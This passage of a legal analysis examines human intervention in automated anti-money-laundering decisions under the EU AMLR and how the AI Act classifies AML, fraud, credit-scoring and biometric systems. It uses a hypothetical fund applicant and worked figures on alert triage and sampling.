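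Suspending a customer's payments can come close to a decision reserved for human intervention. According to Mondaq's *AMLA Publishes Draft Guidelines On Ongoing Monitoring Under Article 26(5) AMLR*, a firm that cannot obtain updated information may temporarily suspend or restrict transactions before it ends the relationship. An indefinite suspension of every transaction is hard to distinguish from a refusal to maintain the relationship, though a week's suspension is not such a refusal. A firm would be wise to involve a person before suspending all transactions indefinitely.

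The list omits reporting, which is odd because a report can lead to a criminal investigation. The AMLR makes the compliance officer, whom the firm's management body appoints, responsible for reporting. Software can draft the report and attach the transactions. But a system that sent every report above a certain score without the officer's knowledge would be difficult to reconcile with that responsibility, even though Article 76(5) does not require human intervention for reporting. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on the compliance officer's role remain in force until AMLA replaces them.

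A firm's duty to report can arise before anyone has looked at the case, because reasonable grounds for suspicion are enough. If software finds strong evidence and the officer opens the file two weeks later, the firm may already be late. The officer's involvement must therefore be prompt as well as genuine.

### Kovač's application

When the administrator's software matches Kovač to the Hungarian director, it raises an alert, which it may do without human intervention. Suppose an AI agent then reads the article, concludes that the two women are different people and closes the alert. Closing the alert is not on the list either. An employee of the fund manager then receives the application with a green tick and no mention of the match, and accepts Kovač.

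A person made the decision on the list, but the agent had already settled the only difficult question in the file. If the agent had been wrong, the employee could not have noticed. Human intervention can hardly ensure accuracy if the reviewer sees only the software's conclusion, so the manager should make sure that the file shows the discarded matches and why each was discarded.

If the article gives too little detail, the agent may leave the alert open, and Kovač's risk score rises. Software may calculate the score, but a person has to be involved before the firm asks her for more evidence. A sensible reviewer would first ask something that settles whether the match is correct, such as whether she has ever run a company in Hungary, before asking Kovač, a dentist, to document a decade of income.

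Another danger is that nobody decides on the application. The software leaves the subscription on hold, no one looks at it, and after three months Kovač invests elsewhere. The argument that the manager never refused her should fail here, as it would under the GDPR, because otherwise a firm could avoid human intervention by never sending refusals. A deadline after which an employee must accept or refuse the application would solve the problem.

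The reviewer must also work for the manager, because the outsourcing rules leave the decision to accept Kovač to that firm. Even a thorough review by the administrator's analyst cannot replace that decision. The manager's employee may rely on the analyst's notes, but needs access to the underlying file and the authority to disagree.

### Automatic approval of a low-risk investor

The AMLR requires human intervention when a firm accepts a customer as well as when it refuses one. This applies even if the customer's identity is confirmed, their name matches nothing on the screening lists and their risk score is low. Many firms would like software to approve these customers, since approval harms nobody and a person who reviews a clean file will seldom find anything.

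The regulation's text suggests that approvals need human intervention too. It covers decisions "to enter" a relationship as well as decisions to refuse one, and the words "to enter" would have no purpose if approvals were exempt. It makes no exception for low-risk customers. If the firm also reduces its checks because the risk is low, that is another decision on the regulation's list.

The rules on simplified due diligence provide no exception either. Mondaq's *Risk-based Approach* explains that a firm may use simplified measures only where it can demonstrate and document that the risk is low, and must still identify the customer. Its examples include verifying identity up to 60 days after onboarding, updating information less often and monitoring less closely. None of these removes the person from the decision to accept the customer.

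A better argument for automatic approval relies on the phrase "subject to", but it fails because the AMLR requires an intervention that ensures the accuracy of the decision. "Subject to" can mean that something has no effect until someone approves it, as with a contract subject to approval, or that it may take effect before it is reviewed. On the second reading, software could accept Kovač at once as long as an employee could step in later. But if nobody ever opened Kovač's file, there would be no intervention to ensure that the decision was accurate.

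It would be even less convincing for a firm to claim that its employees intervened when they wrote the approval criteria. The AMLR separately requires firms to approve their policies, and "such a decision" refers to a decision about a particular customer.

Fully automatic approval is therefore legally risky under the present text, although no court has ruled on it. The human intervention can still be short. Software can collect the documents, run the checks and notify Kovač within seconds that her application is complete, and an employee can confirm the acceptance later that day. For a fund manager with a few dozen applications a week, this takes little staff time. For a retail broker with 5,000 applications a day, spending two minutes on each would take about 167 hours of work daily, or 21 full-time employees. Such firms have the strongest reason to seek a narrower reading from AMLA or the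 courts.

### Approving customers in batches

Article 76(5) sets no minimum review time and does not prohibit one person from approving many customers together. Whether a person made the decisions depends on what they did before approving them. An employee who has opened 40 files and resolved the doubtful points can confirm all 40 with one click. But an employee who clicks once to approve a list of 200 names marked "recommended: approve", without reviewing the files, has left all 200 decisions to the software.

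Sampling lies between these cases. Suppose the employee checks 20 files chosen at random out of 200, finds no errors and approves the rest. If the software has wrongly cleared two of the 200 customers, the chance that neither is in the sample is 180/200 × 179/199, or about 81 per cent. Sampling is useful for measuring how well a system performs over many weeks, but it does not ensure that the decision about any particular customer is accurate. In this example, 180 customers had no human intervention.

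The same problem arises under the GDPR. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* describes a fine that a European data protection authority imposed on an online platform after complaints from 171 people. The platform's system had deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, without any human assessment. The fine can still be appealed. According to both the article and the Working Party's guidelines, routine approval of a system's recommendation is probably not enough human involvement. The fine concerned a system with no reviewer, so it does not show how much review would have satisfied the authority.

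A firm could reasonably let the depth of review vary with the file. An employee might need 30 seconds to confirm that a local applicant's documents agree and that the software found no possible matches, but 20 minutes for an applicant whose name resembles a suspect's. The firm should also be willing to slow down, because an employee who approves 900 applications in an eight-hour day averages 32 seconds on each, even without a break, which leaves no time for the difficult ones.

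The AMLR does not define "meaningful", and related laws use different terms. The GDPR gives people a right to obtain "human intervention" after some automated decisions. The AI Act requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems, which means people supervising them while they are in use. Brewczyńska's *Combatting financial crime with AI* (2026), an article in the *New Journal of European Criminal Law*, criticises the inconsistent terminology on human oversight in the anti-money-laundering rules and the AI Act. It finds similar problems in how the two laws define an AI system and determine its risks, and suggests that their drafters coordinated little.

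One small sign of this is that Article 76(5) of the AMLR refers to the AI Act as "Regulation (EU) 2024/xxx", because the European Union published the AMLR on 19 June 2024, before the AI Act had a number. Brewczyńska is concerned that the mismatch could weaken the human rights protections in the AI Act. The practical risk for a firm is treating one form of human involvement as proof of another. An engineer who watches a screening model for falling accuracy may be overseeing the system, but has not intervened in the decision about Kovač.

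### What AMLA's standards add

On 1 October 2026, AMLA announced that it had finalised three sets of technical standards, covering customer due diligence, the distinction between business relationships and occasional transactions, and arrangements within corporate groups. AMLA has sent them to the European Commission for adoption and proposes that they apply six months after entering into force. To apply from the same day as the AMLR, they would have to enter into force by 10 January 2027.

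AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) sets out the information firms must collect for standard, simplified and enhanced due diligence. AMLA discussed the draft with the European Data Protection Supervisor, but AMLA's mandate for this standard covers the content of due diligence and does not extend to defining meaningful human intervention. AMLA's (2026) overview of its work, updated on 21 July, also lists no instrument under Article 76, although AMLA says the overview is not exhaustive.

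According to Legal 500's *AMLA Finalises Three Regulatory Technical Standards* (2026), AMLA has stressed that the standards are based on principles and add no obligations beyond the AMLR. Legal 500 concludes that each firm will have to justify its own approach to its supervisor. The standards are therefore unlikely to give firms a maximum batch size or a minimum review time. Until AMLA or a court gives more specific guidance, the best available guide is the Article 29 Working Party's GDPR guidance on reviewers' authority, competence and access to data.

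The standards nevertheless affect the list, because they help to determine whether a transaction is occasional. National Law Review's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority Finalises Three Technical Standards on AML/CFT Requirements* notes that firms currently use their own methods to decide this, and that some will have to change the logic of their onboarding and monitoring systems. For example, if a money transfer shop treats each transfer a woman sends abroad as occasional, a person must be involved whenever the shop carries out or refuses one. If it treats her as an ongoing customer, a decision on a single transfer is not on the list.

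The AMLR's list of decisions that require human intervention covers a one-time transfer by a stranger, but software alone may stop an urgent payment by a customer of 20 years. This is strange because the long-standing customer could easily suffer more. Article 22 of the GDPR offers that customer some protection if the effect is serious enough.

Under the due diligence standard, some applications are also unsuited to a standard automated process. Biometric Update's *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* reports that if a customer can use neither physical documents nor a recognised electronic identity, a firm may use another digital method only case by case and with a justification. AMLA's consultation draft of February 2026, *RTS on customer due diligence*, gave asylum seekers, refugees and homeless people as examples of customers who may have legitimate reasons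 for lacking ordinary identity documents. An online form that rejects everyone without a passport would refuse such people without human intervention.

The February draft also dealt with people who invest in a fund through an intermediary. If Kovač bought her units through a bank that held them in its own name, the bank would be the fund's customer. The draft let the fund rely on the bank to identify her, under strict conditions and only if the relationship with the bank posed a low or standard risk. The manager would then need human intervention in its decision to accept the bank, and the bank would need it in its decision to accept Kovač.

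### Purchased scores and the limit on data

Chapter III covers data ranging from identity documents to transaction records, and does not require all of it to come from the customer. According to Mondaq's summary, AMLA's draft monitoring guidelines allow the use of commercial data providers and reliable open sources to update customer information. The manager may therefore use a purchased news database to assess Kovač's reputation, provided the data meet the AMLR's other conditions.

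It is more doubtful that a purchased fraud score falls within the limit. Suppose a vendor rates Kovač's device and email address by combining data from online shops, delivery companies and lenders, and sells the fund manager a score between 0 and 100. The manager could argue that it obtained the score to verify her identity, which is a Chapter III task. But the shops and lenders collected the underlying data for other purposes, which the manager may not know. If buying a score for due diligence were always enough, firms could bring almost any data within the limit by buying it in processed form.

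It would go too far to treat all purchased scores as unlawful. A vendor's confirmation that a passport is genuine is also calculated, and firms plainly need such services for due diligence. It seems more sensible to ask which duty in Chapter III the score serves and whether its inputs are relevant to that duty. A score that shows whether someone is using a stolen identity could pass this test, but one that predicts whether Kovač will dispute card payments could not, because it has little to do with who she is or where her money comes from.

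A firm can keep the second kind of score in a separate fraud system, which needs its own legal basis under the GDPR. If that system rejects applicants, Article 76(5) may still apply, because it lists "any decision" to refuse a business relationship and does not mention the reason. A firm could argue that Article 76 governs only data processing for anti-money-laundering purposes. It is safer to have a person review refusals on fraud grounds too, and to keep the score out of the money-laundering assessment.

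Information that a firm already holds for other reasons raises a similar question. Before selling Kovač units in the fund, a broker may ask about her income and investment goals to decide whether they suit her. The February draft encouraged firms to consider such information before asking for it again. Mondaq's *2026 AML/CFT Consultations* welcomes the change but notes that it appeared in a recital, which is not binding, and did not specify how far reuse may go. If Chapter III requires the broker to know Kovač's source of funds, using her earlier answer seems acceptable, but loading her entire investment file into a risk model would be much harder to justify.

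Read literally, the limit might also exclude every language model, because these models learn from text that no bank collected for due diligence. Yet the same paragraph expressly permits processes involving AI, so it makes more sense to apply the limit to the information about a customer that the system uses when it helps to reach a decision. Under this reading, an agent may read the newspaper article about Kovács, but should not browse Kovač's holiday photographs to see whether she lives beyond her means.

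Training an AI model on customers' personal data still needs a legal basis. Roussos and Hajduk argue that a firm's legal obligation to fight money laundering may not be enough, because the law does not explicitly require AI. They consider legitimate interest a viable alternative, which requires the firm to weigh its need for the data against the rights of the people concerned.

Article 76 adds conditions for sensitive data, such as political opinions. The firm must tell customers that it may process such data. The data must come from reliable sources and be accurate and up to date, and the firm must keep it highly secure and avoid decisions that would lead to biased and discriminatory outcomes. The firm may not make commercial use of any personal data it processes under the AMLR. The manager cannot, for example, use Kovač's proof of wealth to decide which investments to advertise to her.

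### Whether Article 76(5) authorises automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 76(5) looks like a law that could authorise solely automated decisions under Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR. It states that firms may adopt automated decisions, uses the GDPR's definition of profiling and gives customers the right to an explanation and to challenge the decision. Article 22(2)(b) requires only authorisation, so it does not matter here that firms have no explicit duty to use AI, although the lack of such a duty weakens legal obligation as a basis for training models.

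The question hardly matters for decisions on the list. If a person has intervened meaningfully, the decision is not solely automated, so the firm normally needs no exception from Article 22. Without that intervention, the firm has breached a condition of Article 76(5) and cannot rely on the permission in that article.

The authorisation matters for decisions that are not on the list but have a serious effect, such as a long hold on a large payment. For these decisions, Article 76(5) seems to lack some of the safeguards that SCHUFA requires in an authorising law. It lets the customer challenge a decision but does not expressly give a right to human intervention in decisions outside the list. It does not mention statistical methods, and the ban on discriminatory outcomes in Article 76 refers to sensitive data and data about crime.

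A court could fill these gaps by reading the AMLR together with the GDPR, since the AMLR is meant to supplement it. A right to human review may also be implicit, because a challenge would achieve little if the same software repeated its answer. This reading is plausible, and the legislature would probably prefer it. But under SCHUFA, the law itself must provide the safeguards, and a firm cannot repair a defective law by adding its own. A bank that relies on Article 76(5) for an automatic hold should still offer prompt human review, which makes the hold easier to defend and limits the harm if the bank is wrong.

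Article 76(5) permits automated decisions only by obliged entities, and the vendor in Kovač's case is not one. If its risk ratings count as automated decisions under SCHUFA, the vendor could not rely on that permission, even if every fund manager that bought a rating had an employee review it carefully.

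## How the AI Act classifies anti-money-laundering and fraud systems

The AMLR's conditions apply to decisions about customers, whereas most duties under the AI Act depend on a system's intended purpose, regardless of what the system later decides. The fund manager may therefore need a person to approve Marta Kovač's application, even though the vendor whose AI screened her has few duties under the AI Act.

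According to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the Act has four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems subject only to transparency duties, and a minimal-risk tier that contains most AI. Anti-money-laundering and fraud systems mostly belong in the two lower tiers. Those in a higher tier are usually there because they also perform another function, such as judging whether a person can repay a loan or profiling suspects for the police.

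### What puts a system on the high-risk list

A stand-alone AI system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the AI Act, a closed list of uses in eight areas that include biometrics, essential services and law enforcement. Annex III does not mention anti-money-laundering. The provider defines the intended purpose, but cannot do so just by adding a disclaimer. According to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, the instructions for use, the technical documentation and any promotional material all count as evidence of that purpose. A vendor that forbids credit scoring in its terms of use but advertises it on its website has a high-risk product.

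The Act applies only to AI systems, and fixed rules that people write generally do not count as AI. The letter count that matched "Kovac" with "Kovacs" is therefore probably outside the Act, but the AMLR's conditions for automated decisions cover it.

The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The consultation closed in July, and Legal 500 reported on 20 November that the Commission had not yet adopted a final version. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* found no formal timetable, while Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's blog post, gives the end of 2026 as the Commission's target. The guidelines will not be binding even after adoption. According to the general principles in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines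 on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

In paragraph 70 of the draft, the European Commission says that human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the high-risk list. The AI Act treats human oversight as a duty for systems that are already high-risk. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, a genuine human review can take a decision outside the prohibition. A bank's AI credit scoring system is high-risk under the AI Act even if underwriters carefully check every score. A payment company's fraud model that blocks cards without human review is not high-risk, though the GDPR may well restrict what it does.

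What people do can matter indirectly, through an exemption in Article 6(3) that the Commission calls the filter. A system on the list escapes the high-risk class if it meets one of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects departures from earlier decision-making patterns, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
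- It prepares for an assessment that comes later.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Software that turns scanned bank statements into searchable text for a loan file could qualify. Software that scores the statements or labels some of them "useful" goes beyond a procedural task, and a system that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for the assessment. A provider that uses the filter must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

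The filter exempts some systems on the high-risk list, but never those that profile people. This profiling rule applies only to systems whose purpose is on the list, so a money-laundering risk score is not high-risk merely because it is profiling.

### Creditworthiness and the exception for fraud

Point 5(b) of Annex III, the entry that matters most to financial firms, covers AI systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The score may be a number, a ranking or a label, and may draw on income, payment behaviour or demographic data. A system that assesses only companies is outside point 5(b), and under the draft this is true even when it looks at an owner who is backing a company's loan.

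Point 5 is about access to essential services. Recital 58 of the Act mentions financial resources, housing, electricity and telecommunications. In the draft, the Commission adds bank accounts, payment services, ordinary loans, credit cards and mortgages. It excludes the purchase of stocks and securities, margin trading, complex financial instruments, premium credit cards and loans for leisure or travel.

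Kovač's purchase of fund units closely resembles a purchase of securities, so if the manager used AI to check whether she could afford later instalments, that system would probably fall outside point 5(b). A broker's system that decides how much she may borrow against securities she already owns would probably fall outside it too, even though it controls her access to credit. The broker's system becomes high-risk if the broker also uses it for ordinary personal loans, because the high-risk category includes systems intended for both essential and non-essential services. The provider must be able to show the authorities that its system is only for non-essential services.

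The exclusion of investment services is less certain than the firm wording of the draft guidelines suggests. Point 5(b) refers to creditworthiness without distinguishing between a mortgage and a margin loan, and the Commission derives that distinction from the heading of point 5 and from recital 58. A court could decide that a €200,000 loan against someone's life savings deserves the same protection as a smaller bank loan. A broker that relies on the exclusion for its compliance has reason to check the final guidelines.

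The fraud exception applies only if detecting fraud is the system's main intended use. The Commission's typical example is a tool that spots forged identity documents or altered income statements. Such a tool stays outside point 5(b) even if a lender later uses its output to assess creditworthiness.

Anti-money-laundering systems are not covered by this exception. Paragraph 309 of the draft gives two reasons: other EU legislation already regulates these activities, and they are not related to financial fraud. The second reason is odd, because the two kinds of work overlap so much. But the systems do not need the exception, because the Commission also accepts that they fall outside point 5(b) as long as they are not intended to assess creditworthiness. This makes sense, since point 5(b) concerns whether Kovač could repay a loan, not whether her money is clean.

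The classification leaves a gap for people who lose or are refused a bank account because of a money-laundering score. The Commission counts a bank account as an essential service, but a bank that refuses one on the basis of such a score has not assessed creditworthiness, so point 5(b) does not apply. The refusal may do more harm than the rejection of a €1,000 loan, for which the AI would be high-risk. A person refused an account in this way has to rely mainly on the AMLR and the GDPR.

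### A transaction monitor

Point 5(b) does not apply to an AI model that a bank uses only for the transaction monitoring the AMLR requires, because the model does not assess creditworthiness.

The other candidate is point 6, on law enforcement, which covers five uses of AI by or on behalf of law enforcement authorities. In the draft, the European Commission treats a private firm that acts under its own legal obligation as acting on its own behalf rather than on behalf of law enforcement. Its example is an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its duty under EU law to detect money laundering. The bank's monitor is therefore not high-risk, although it profiles customers, and it would not become high-risk even if it closed alerts without human involvement.

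The draft treats a firm differently if an authority has delegated work to it or asked for its support in a specific case. If the police ask a bank to watch a named customer's account, the bank may be acting on their behalf. One such request would not change the purpose the vendor designed the monitoring system for, but it would be hard to argue that a product sold for profiling suspects at the request of the police falls outside point 6.

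Banks should also find out who else buys the product. According to William Fry, a system with a broad intended purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is on the list. If a vendor markets one monitoring system both to banks for compliance and to police forces for profiling suspects, the banks' copy could therefore be high-risk.

### A combined fraud and credit score

An online lender buys a system that gives each applicant one number between 0 and 100, based on the chance that the application is fraudulent and the chance that the applicant will not repay. The system is high-risk because the number helps to establish creditworthiness, and detecting fraud does not take precedence over that purpose.

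The vendor might respond by splitting the product into a fraud module and a credit module. But under paragraph 75 of the draft, the Commission would classify several AI systems as one if together they influence an individual decision, to stop providers from designing products to avoid the rules. A module that would be exempt on its own would then lose its exemption.

This appears to conflict with the Commission's view that a fraud tool remains outside point 5(b) even when its output feeds a credit assessment, but the two can probably be reconciled by looking at what the fraud module does. If the module finds a forged payslip and an investigator confirms the forgery, it has detected fraud, and the lender would want the module whether or not it used AI for credit scoring. If the module assigns an applicant a 30 per cent chance of fraud and the only consequence is that her credit score falls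 by 40 points, the module is part of the credit scoring, because nobody is trying to find out whether there was a fraud.

The fraud exception does not cover anti-money-laundering modules, so they are more easily classified as high-risk. The Commission would treat one as high-risk if it is both functionally linked to a credit assessment and intended for that purpose. A lender that marks down borrowers for a high money-laundering score risks this classification. It would also have difficulty complying with the AMLR's restrictions on using the data for other purposes, which is another reason to keep the two systems separate.

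Paragraph 75 extends to AI agents that carry out linked actions. A bank might license a general-purpose agent to write up alerts, and an employee in the lending department might have it assess whether applicants can afford their loans. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) points out that a user who uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider under Article 25. The bank would then have to meet a provider's duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's. Legal 500 explains that the 2026 amendments specify the information, technical access and assistance that the original provider owes to the new one, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover for breaches. Because that help comes after the bank has taken on the duties, the bank would do better to restrict what employees can use the agent for.

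Insurers have no equivalent of the fraud exception. An AI system that assesses risk or sets prices for life or health insurance remains high-risk even if it also detects fraud, unless the fraud function is a distinct system. For this purpose, the Commission counts personal pension products that can significantly affect a person's livelihood in old age as life insurance, but not insurance-based investment products.

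### A biometric identity check

Comparing Kovač's selfie with her passport photograph only confirms that she is the person she claims to be. This makes it biometric verification, which the AI Act excludes from the high-risk uses of biometrics. The Commission's examples of such verification include identifying traders during onboarding and logging in to a bank account. The exclusion does not affect the GDPR, which still treats the data as sensitive.

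The classification may change if the vendor also searches a gallery of known fraudsters for Kovač's face, because the software is then used to establish who she is by comparing her with many people. Such a system is high-risk if the identification is "remote", meaning that it happens without the person's active involvement, typically at a distance.

Kovač holds the phone herself, which may suggest that the search is not remote, but the draft contains examples that support either view. If a traveller stands in front of the camera at an automated border gate for a passport check and the system simultaneously searches a criminal database, the Commission considers this remote identification. But it considers visitors to a secure event actively involved when they know in advance that entry depends on a comparison with a terrorism watchlist and step up to the scanner.

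The most plausible explanation is that people must knowingly take part in the identification itself. Kovač took a selfie to prove her identity, but she did not knowingly take part in a hidden search for her among fraudsters. Mentioning the search in the privacy notice would not change this, because the Commission considers merely informing people insufficient. A vendor that includes such a search should plan for its system to be classified as high-risk unless the final guidelines are more lenient.

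Fraud systems also recognise people by how they type. A system that compares Kovač's typing with her earlier logins, to check that a thief has not taken over her account, resembles verification. But the Commission lists matching a fraudulent message to its author through stored typing patterns as an example of remote identification. The fraud exception in point 5(b) does not cover remote identification, because it applies only to creditworthiness and credit scores. A tool that infers nervousness from a customer's face or typing raises a further problem, because Annex III lists emotion recognition separately.

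### A tool used by a financial intelligence unit

A financial intelligence unit receives thousands of reports from banks and uses AI to find those that concern the same network of accounts. Recital 59 excludes from point 6 AI systems specifically intended for the administrative task of analysing information under EU anti-money-laundering law, so the tool is not high-risk while the unit uses it for that task. This applies even though the unit is a public authority and its work may end in a prosecution.

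In the draft, the European Commission goes by a unit's function rather than its name or place in the government. For bodies with mixed powers, it asks whether the system serves their law enforcement work. A unit inside a police force could use a tool for administrative analysis, but if detectives also used it to profile suspects, the tool would fall under point 6(e), which covers profiling in criminal investigations.

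According to the draft, a system that detects suspicious patterns in transactions is generally outside point 6(e), even when the police use it and investigators can later link the transactions to people. It becomes high-risk if it builds profiles from names, account numbers and other personal data and assesses the people themselves. For example, software that finds 30 accounts passing the same money in a circle is outside point 6(e), but it becomes high-risk if it also ranks the account holders by how likely each is to be the organiser. The filter does not exempt it in that case, because it profiles them.

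The Commission calls these borderline cases. The boundary may be less useful in practice than it appears, because the circle of accounts is of little interest to investigators until it leads to a person. A provider that wants to stay outside point 6(e) would have to leave it to investigators to connect the accounts to a person.

### The ban on predicting crime from profiling alone

A few designs may be unlawful even if a firm supervises them well. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a natural person committing a criminal offence based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Infringements can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

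The ban mainly targets predictive policing, but it can also apply to private firms. According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary, the Commission's February 2025 guidelines apply it to private actors that predict, to comply with the law, whether a person will offend, as in anti-money-laundering checks. A bank's monitoring system can therefore fall under the ban even though the bank's legal duty keeps the system off the law enforcement part of the high-risk list. The ban generally does not cover systems that profile companies rather than people.

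Stevens & Bolton lists some of the traits in the guidelines: nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car. A provider cannot avoid the rule by adding a token factor of another kind, because any additional factors must be real, substantial and meaningful.

Suppose Kovač has not yet made a payment, and a system uses her birthplace, address and car to calculate an 80 per cent chance that she will launder money. This is very close to what the Act prohibits. Another system detects that €400,000 has arrived in her account from companies she never mentioned, although she declared an annual income of €70,000. This system relies on something that has happened and that an analyst can verify.

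The Act exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. Recital 42, as the Commission explains it, covers cases where there is already a reasonable suspicion. An analyst who knows that a payment came from the victim of a scam can therefore use AI to trace where the money went next. A system that makes a prediction from someone's nationality is not exempt just because a person clicks "confirm", since there were no such facts before the prediction.

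The exemption does not fit the risk score that a firm calculates for every new customer, because most new customers are not suspected of anything. For these scores, the firm has to argue that it is not predicting crime solely from profiling. This is difficult because the AMLR requires firms to consider factors such as where a customer lives, and the GDPR defines profiling broadly enough to include evaluating how a customer spends money. On the broadest reading, the AI Act would prohibit almost any AI that helps with the individual risk analysis the AMLR requires.

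A court is unlikely to accept that result. An ordinary risk score determines how closely the firm should examine a relationship, rather than predicting that Kovač will commit an offence. It can also include verifiable information about the product, the source of the money and the payments. The European Commission's 2026 draft supports this approach by analogy. The Commission considers that customs authorities are outside the ban when they predict illicit imports from verifiable information about goods and an importer's earlier involvement in crime, and a person reviews the result.

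The analogy is weaker for a new customer with no history, whose score may be based on little more than residence, nationality and occupation. Firms should use such a score only to decide how much information to request, and should be wary of software that presents it as a probability of criminality. They should also test how much the score changes when the payment data change. If it barely changes, it depends almost entirely on personal traits.

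### When a fraud score becomes social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) separately bans social scoring, including by private companies. The ban applies when a score based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, lawful fraud detection is not prohibited as such.

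Those guidelines give the example of a welfare agency, which may not estimate the risk of benefit fraud from a spouse's nationality or from behaviour on social platforms, but may use relevant data that it collected lawfully for allocating the benefit. The ban can apply when one organisation produces the score and another uses it. Adding a human assessment does not avoid the ban if the score plays a sufficiently important part in the final decision.

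This affects the purchased score based on Kovač's device and online shopping. If the score falls because she shops late at night or often returns clothes, the manager would treat her worse as an investor because of unrelated behaviour. A firm that respects the AMLR's limit on data can much more easily show that its score has a lawful and specific purpose.

### Duties that remain for other systems

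Not all anti-money-laundering and fraud systems are high-risk under the AI Act. banking.vision's *High-risk AI in banking* claims more broadly that many typical banking uses are high-risk. This is fair for consumer credit scoring, but a vendor that says the same of every transaction monitor is either mistaken about the Act or trying to sell a compliance package. A firm that makes this mistake may spend its budget on the wrong requirements and neglect the AMLR's rules on human intervention, which apply whatever class the system is in.

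The oversight requirements of Articles 14 and 26 and the right to an explanation in Article 86 do not apply to a monitor that is not high-risk, but the Act's prohibitions do. Article 4 also requires providers and deployers to support their employees' AI literacy, the ability to understand and use AI properly. Legal 500 notes that, since the 2026 amendments, firms do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. Sensible training for an analyst who handles alerts would cover both how to operate the model and what it cannot detect.

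Article 50 adds transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. If a chatbot asks Kovač for proof of where her money came from, she must be able to know that she is dealing with AI. Telling her this does not reveal whether anyone suspects her. Providers of systems that generate text or images must also mark the output in a machine-readable way, which may affect agents that draft letters to customers. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) covers the Commission's final guidelines on these duties, published in the Official Journal on 12 November. A model that only scores payments in the background neither talks to customers nor generates content for them, so Article 50 will usually not apply to it.

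Supervisors can act before the high-risk rules start. According to banking.vision, Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, already checks whether firms use prohibited practices and meet the transparency duties. A firm should therefore keep a short written record of each system's purpose, the data it uses and why it falls outside Annex III. The EU database cannot replace this record. A provider that relies on the filter must register its system there, but systems outside Annex III need not be registered, so a missing entry does not show whether the vendor classified its product correctly.

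## Closing alerts by software

The AMLR does not list closing an alert among the decisions that need human intervention, and most monitoring systems fall outside the AI Act's strict rules. A firm may therefore let software dismiss an alert that no employee has seen. Firms want to do this because most alerts are false alarms and analysts' time is expensive.

The Dutch Banking Association's white paper *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* describes the usual method. Once analysts have reviewed enough alerts from a rule-based system, the bank trains a second model on the results. This model estimates the probability that each new alert is correct and closes those that score below a threshold the bank chooses. The industry calls this triage or noise reduction.

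### What a second model changes

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 transactions in a month, of which 1,000 are suspicious. Its monitor flags 90 per cent of the suspicious transactions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. The second model then closes 75 per cent of the false alerts and 2 per cent of the true ones. These figures are invented.

| | Suspicious | Innocent | Total | Suspicious share |
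|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Alerts from the monitor | 900 | 19,980 | 20,880 | 4.3% |
| Alerts the second model closes | 18 | 14,985 | 15,003 | 0.12% |
| Alerts left for analysts | 882 | 4,995 | 5,877 | 15% |

An error rate of 2 per cent produces so many false alerts because innocent transactions outnumber suspicious ones by 999 to 1. The second model reduces the number of alerts analysts open for each true one from about 23 to about seven. At ten minutes per alert, their work falls from 3,480 hours to about 980.

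In return, the bank loses 18 true cases, on top of the 100 that the monitor never flagged. It could use the time saved to find more of those 100. If a more sensitive monitor caught 93 per cent of suspicious transactions and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the others, the second model would leave about 8,400 alerts, 911 of them true. Analysts would then receive more true cases than they did before the bank had the second model, for 40 per cent of the work. This is a good argument for automatic closure, provided the second model performs as well on the additional alerts as on the old ones.

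Analysts also wrongly dismiss some true alerts, and the software's errors add to theirs. If analysts dismiss 5 per cent of the true alerts they see, they miss 45 of the original 900 when working without the software. When the software has already wrongly closed 18, they miss about 44 of the remaining 882, for a total of 62. The total would be lower if the shorter queue made them more careful.

The Dutch Banking Association wants a new system to be a net improvement, even if it misses some cases the old one would have found. That is reasonable, but an overall figure can hide the loss of most cases of one type of crime. Suppose 15 of the 18 missed cases involve human trafficking, and only 20 of the monitor's alerts involved trafficking at all. The model has then missed three quarters of the trafficking cases, while its overall error rate on true alerts is still 2 per cent. The association therefore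 recommends checking each risk separately. Analysts have to sort the missed cases by hand, because the explanation of a very low score gives little information about what the customer was doing.

### Finding 18 errors among 15,003 closures

According to the Dutch Banking Association, business and compliance staff check closures at random to confirm that a model is still accurate. Such checks can easily miss rare errors. If staff check 500 of the 15,003 closures, each hidden case has a 96.67 per cent chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that the sample misses all 18 is 0.9667 to the power of 18, or about 54 per cent.

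Staff would have to check about 2,300 closures to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden case. A common rule of thumb, which divides three by the error rate, gives a higher figure of 2,500 because it ignores the limited size of the pool. The 2,300 checks would take 383 hours at ten minutes each, about 15 per cent of the time the second model saved.

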